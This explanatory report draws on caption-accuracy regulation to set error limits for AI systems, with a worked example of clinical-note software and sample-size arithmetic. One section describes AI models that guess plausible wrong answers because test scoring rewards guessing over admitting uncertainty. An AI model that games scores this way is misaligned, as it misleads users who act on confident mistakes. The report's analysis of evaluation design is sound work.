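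Next, the sector has to decide how much worse one error is than another. Canada's guidelines reserve the heaviest deduction for captions that make sense but are wrong because, in the CRTC's words, the viewer "cannot tell that the meaning is false". A good test for AI errors in any sector is whether the user can spot them, since people can ask about nonsense but act on a plausible mistake. A sector can also give more weight to errors in the facts that matter most to it, such as doses or account numbers, whereas Canada's evaluators have to ignore how important a subject is.

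Weighting errors by severity isn't enough to prevent false statements, since a score of 98 can still allow several a minute. Separate limits for major errors and for all errors, which the FCC considered in 2020, would fix this. Testers would still have to classify each error, but two classes cause fewer disputes than four or five.

Omissions and delay each need their own measure. The captions for the Adelaide news bulletin of June 2024 scored 98.87 although they omitted a quarter of the sentences in the weather report. The method of averaging also matters. The FCC asked whether each test call or each minute should carry equal weight. If each minute does, a two-minute emergency call with useless captions barely changes the average when the other calls include an hour of good ones.

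A delay limit also needs a check on whatever a company might sacrifice to meet it, such as the readable caption speed that British broadcasters gave up.

### Whom to test it on

A test should resemble the work the software will do. MITRE's working group wanted its test calls to match real ones, and it excluded any audio that providers had used to tune their software. If a provider objected that the test left out an accent or topic found among its customers, a separate study would check whether the test scores predicted the provider's results for those callers.

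Even with a realistic mix, a limit that covers only the average, as the FCC's draft did, can hide a group that the software serves badly. Setting a minimum for each group of speakers and users that the software is known to work differently for would address this. Thompson and colleagues found that hard of hearing viewers penalised late captions much more than deaf viewers did, so an average delay that suits most viewers may still be too long for hard of hearing viewers.

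### Where the number comes from

A limit can be based on what users need or on what the service already achieves. Canada based both of its word-accuracy limits on what the service already achieved, and the English one was too strict for most programmes while the French one is now too lenient. A limit based on performance therefore needs the regular comparison with users' needs that MITRE's working group recommended.

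When software replaces people, the starting point is the error rate of the people it replaces, because a higher limit would make the service worse. That comparison is too strict when nobody provided the service before. The FDA accepted software that misses about one case of diabetic eye disease in eight, which is a large improvement for a patient who would otherwise never see a specialist. Whoever sets the limit should state which situation it assumes, because a hospital could also buy the eye software to replace a specialist.

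Leaving the limit to a standards organisation, as MITRE's working group wanted, can delay it for years. The FCC asked in 2020 whether it should set default limits in the meantime, but it never set any. A provisional limit with an expiry date would have given the standards organisation something to improve.

### Testers, a way out and an end date

Companies have better access to their own errors than anyone else, but also stronger reasons to overlook them. One remedy is a full independent test, and a cheaper one is the British method, in which Ofcom picked the samples and a university checked the broadcasters' scores. MITRE's working group said that a provider should also be able to challenge its result before a body other than the tester. Similarly, the industry council that oversees Canada's evaluators told the CRTC that it would give up that work if it also had to judge viewers' complaints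 about captions.

An error limit works only if records are kept. Australian broadcasters, for example, must keep recordings for 90 days after a broadcast, according to ACMA's *WIN breaches captioning record-keeping requirements* (2026).

Users also need something to fall back on when the software fails. American television distributors must publish a telephone number for viewers whose captions fail during a programme, according to the eCFR. If nobody is on duty, the distributor has 24 hours to call back. A delay like that is useless to someone in the middle of a phone conversation, so TDI and other organisations want callers to be able to switch to a human assistant. Software can also be the fallback, and the FCC has asked whether it could caption a call until an assistant is free.

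Finally, the limit needs an end date. Australia's first captioning standard was due to expire on 1 October 2023, Knox reports, so ACMA had to review it. Canada's French figure has no end date and has never changed. Each significant update to an AI system should also trigger a new test, because a new version can be worse than the old one for some speakers, as Metzger and colleagues found with accents.

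### A hypothetical example: AI that writes clinical notes

Suppose a network of clinics buys software that listens to appointments and drafts a note for each patient's record. The doctor reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. The network produces 200,000 notes a year. All the limits in this example are invented.

| | Serious error | Minor error |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A false or missing fact that could change treatment and that a later reader could not correct from the note | Any other fault |
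| Examples | 50 milligrams for 15; an examination that never took place; no mention of the patient's chest pain | A misspelt street name; a clumsy sentence; the same symptom listed twice |
| Limit | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 signed notes contains one | At least 95 percent of drafts contain no more than three |

A limit of 1 in 1,000 would still allow almost 200 patients a year to have a serious error in their records. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how accurate the notes were before, so the network should have evaluators score a sample of notes that doctors wrote without the software, using the same definitions. If 5 in 1,000 of those notes contain a serious error, software that meets the limit would be a large improvement. If only 1 in 5,000 do, the software could meet the limit and still make the notes worse.

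The limit on serious errors applies to signed notes because those are what the next doctor or pharmacist reads. But the network also has to count serious errors in the drafts. If 1 draft in 100 contains a serious error and doctors catch nine out of ten, about 1 signed note in 1,000 will still contain one. If doctors skim and catch only half, the rate rises to 5 in 1,000, even though the software hasn't changed.

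Missing information is harder to score than wrong information. A blank under "allergies" could mean that the patient has none, that the doctor didn't ask or that the software missed the answer. MITRE's working group suggested that captioned phones show when there is nothing to caption, so that users can tell silence from a failure. To make the same distinction in the notes, the software should write "not discussed" or "unclear" instead of leaving a blank, and evaluators should count the unclear entries separately.

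Evaluators can check all this only against a recording, and some patients will not want the clinic to keep one. The network could ask a random sample of patients for permission and delete each recording once an evaluator has scored the note. Patients who refuse may differ from those who agree, for example because they came about something embarrassing. Actors could cover these subjects by playing patients in some appointments, with the correct facts written down beforehand. This resembles the FCC's idea that ordinary registered users could make test calls, which providers would handle and bill like any others. Two trained clinicians would grade each note separately, because graders often disagree.

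The delay limit depends on how clinics use the notes. A doctor should sign a note before anyone uses it to write a prescription or referral letter. Errors are harder to excuse once there has been time to correct them. Canadian broadcasters have a comparable duty when they repeat a live programme unchanged. They must correct the captions first if at least 24 hours have passed since the programme ended or, for news, at least twice the programme's running time.

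### How many notes to check

Suppose evaluators check 100 drafts and 98 meet the limit for minor errors. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 93 to 99.5 percent, so the software may be below the required 95 percent. If 294 out of 300 drafts pass, which is also 98 percent, the range narrows to about 96 to 99 percent, and the network can be fairly confident that the software meets the requirement. MITRE's working group advised against basing decisions on differences that fall within such a margin of error.

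Measuring rare errors requires far larger samples. If the true rate of serious errors were 1 in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 notes would contain none about 5 percent of the time. So if evaluators find none in 3,000 notes, they can be 95 percent confident that the rate is lower than 1 in 1,000. Each error they find increases the sample size needed to show this.

| Serious errors found | Notes needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
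|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 4,750 |
| 2 | About 6,300 |

If checking a note against the recording takes ten minutes, checking 3,000 notes takes 500 hours, or 1,000 hours if two evaluators check every note. The test can also fail good software. A product with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, would have less than a one-in-four chance of getting through 3,000 notes without a serious error. Even a product with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would fail about a quarter of the time.

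A larger sample is fairer to both sides. With 10,000 notes, the network could accept up to four serious errors and keep the same confidence. The product with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would then almost always pass. The better of two vendors has a reason to help pay for the larger test, since a small one can't show which product is better.

The network doesn't have to check all these notes before it starts. Canada gave broadcasters six months before the score of 98 became compulsory, but made them measure from the first day. The clinics could do the same and require doctors to compare every draft with their own notes during the trial period. After that, evaluators could check 500 notes a month. If exactly 1 in 1,000 notes had a serious error, they would find three or more in only about one month in 70, so finding three in a month would be a good reason to suspend the software and go back to having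 doctors write the notes.

To prove that the software meets the same minimum for each of five groups of patients, the network would need a sample of 3,000 notes from each group. It may never have that many from patients with severely slurred speech. If evaluators check 50 of these patients' notes and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be almost 6 percent. The network can't prove that the software is safe for these patients, so the doctor should write or fully check their notes until better evidence exists. Minor errors are common enough to measure in small groups, and if their rate is high, serious errors are probably more common too.

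Meeting summaries need much less checking than clinical notes. Suppose a company uses AI to summarise its internal meetings, and counts it as a serious error when a summary gives a decision or deadline that nobody agreed to. People who attended can correct it the next day, so a limit of 1 summary in 50 may be enough. The company can test this itself, and 150 summaries without a serious error would show that the software meets the limit. But if a manager uses a summary as evidence in a disciplinary case, or a deaf employee relies on it instead of captions, people may not correct a mistake in time, and the summary needs limits closer to those for clinical notes.

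### Wrong answers and refusals

A captioner who misses a word can either guess or leave it out. AI systems have the same choice when they don't know an answer, and they differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions and calculates how often each model guesses when it can't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026) reports a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026) gives the rates for three other models. The last two columns of the table below show what would happen if each model failed to answer 40 out of 100 questions correctly.

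| Model | Guesses when it can't answer correctly | Wrong answers | Questions left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59 percent | 24 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50 percent | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11 percent | 4 | 36 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4 percent | 2 | 38 |

All four would have an accuracy of 60 percent in this example, so they would all pass or all fail an accuracy limit, even though the first would give twelve times as many wrong answers as the last. The guessing rate can also mislead on its own. A model that misses 5 questions in 100 and guesses on 3 of them has a guessing rate of 60 percent, but it gives fewer wrong answers than a model that misses 80 and guesses on 4, which has a rate of 5 percent. A limit therefore has to count wrong answers and refusals separately, as shares of all the questions.

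Caption scoring rules determine how sure a captioner should be before guessing, although nobody seems to have chosen that threshold. Word error rate counts a missing word and a wrong word equally, so a captioner who is unsure loses nothing by guessing. The Canadian version of NER deducts 0.25 points for a missing detail and 1 point for a false one, so guessing improves the expected score when the captioner is more than 75 percent sure. For a whole idea, which loses 0.5 points if left out, the threshold is 50 percent. Those thresholds may be acceptable for hockey commentary but not for a drug dose. To discourage software from writing any dose it is less than 99 percent sure of, the penalty for a false dose would have to be 100 times the penalty for a missing one.

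Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proposed a similar calculation for AI tests in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). The instructions for each test would include a confidence threshold, and the model should answer only if its confidence is above it. A correct answer would earn one point and "I don't know" would earn none. A wrong answer would lose three points at a threshold of 75 percent and nine at 90 percent. They argued that most existing tests give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who want high scores train their models to guess.

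Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in *The Conversation* that people would soon abandon a chatbot that often said it didn't know. That may be true of consumers who want a quick answer, and it is a reason not to let the market decide how often AI should admit that it doesn't know. A clinic has different interests, because its doctors were at the appointment and can fill in a gap that the software has marked, but they may not notice a plausible wrong dose.

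Refusals also need a limit, because software that marked every second sentence as unclear could avoid serious errors and still save the doctor no time.

### Where captions are a poor guide

A caption evaluator can listen to the recording and write down what the speaker said, but people may still disagree about what they heard. MITRE's working group gives the example of a caption that reads "I just wanted to give you a call" where the reference transcript has "want". If the testers decide that a listener could have heard either word, they count "wanted" as correct too.

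Many AI outputs have no reference text, and two good summaries of the same meeting may have almost no sentences in common. Evaluators can still find false statements by checking each statement in a summary against the recording, and find omissions by checking whether the summary contains the decisions that the participants listed beforehand. The clinical notes would need both checks, because a recording shows what the patient said but not which of it belonged in the record.

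Error limits are even harder to set for advice, such as a recommended treatment or investment, because no recording contains the right answer and a good recommendation can turn out badly. A sector can ask several experts to judge the same cases independently. If they often disagree, it can't enforce a strict limit, because the measured error rate would depend on which expert judged the cases. It could still set limits for the parts that have a right answer, such as whether the software used the patient's correct weight.

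Captions also leave every decision to the reader, whereas an AI agent, which carries out tasks such as booking travel or paying invoices, makes some decisions itself. If an agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time and nobody corrects its mistakes, it completes a 20-step task without an error only about two times in three. An error limit for agents should therefore apply to the whole task, and it should depend on whether mistakes can be undone. A wrong hotel booking can usually be cancelled, but an agent should get a person's approval before it deletes records or sends a large payment, however low its average error rate is.

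Software errors can also be less independent than human ones. A tired stenographer spoils the captions for one programme, but if a thousand clinics use the same model and an update makes it misread a drug name, they all get the same error on the same day. Evaluators in one clinic might need weeks to find it, so clinics that use the same product should share their error counts.

### When the score replaces what users want

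Thompson and colleagues raise an objection to caption scores that applies to any numerical limit. Their participants often disagreed about the same clip, and a single score settles those disagreements in advance for everyone. The paper borrows the term "value capture" from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues in *The Score* (2026) that metrics "drain the world of diversity of meanings". Broadcasters and regulators could come to care about the score instead of the viewers it stands for, even though a good score doesn't guarantee that anyone enjoys the programme.

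Canada's 95 percent rule made captions worse, and Channel Seven used its score to defend a bulletin with missing captions. Scoring could make clinical notes worse too. If evaluators penalise every missing fact, the software will learn to write long notes that include everything, and the next doctor may miss the important line.

Thompson and colleagues suggest separating the caption record from its presentation. Regulators would use scores to track progress towards complete, verbatim captions with full descriptions of sounds. The viewer's television or phone would then adapt the text, for example by shortening it or adding speakers' names, so regulators would no longer have to settle questions of taste through the scores. This approach would need new technical standards, and it isn't clear that adapting the text helps. In an earlier experiment by the same team, slowing down the video helped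 viewers more than captions edited by a language model.

Doing without numbers also has drawbacks, since American viewers still can't compare caption quality on two channels. Value capture is a strong argument against combining everything into one score and rewarding companies for raising it. It is a weaker argument against a minimum standard for serious errors, because patients who disagree widely about what makes a good note all want it to give the right dose.

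The people who use the service should also have a say in the definitions and weights, and in when to change them. MITRE's working group wanted an independent research company to regularly survey a random sample of users about which qualities matter most to them. When Canada gave caption users seats on the panel that oversees its evaluators, their organisations said members had struggled to afford travel to earlier meetings and asked for the panel's budget to cover it. The CRTC left that for the panel to decide. A sector that wants patients to help define a serious error should budget for their expenses from the start.
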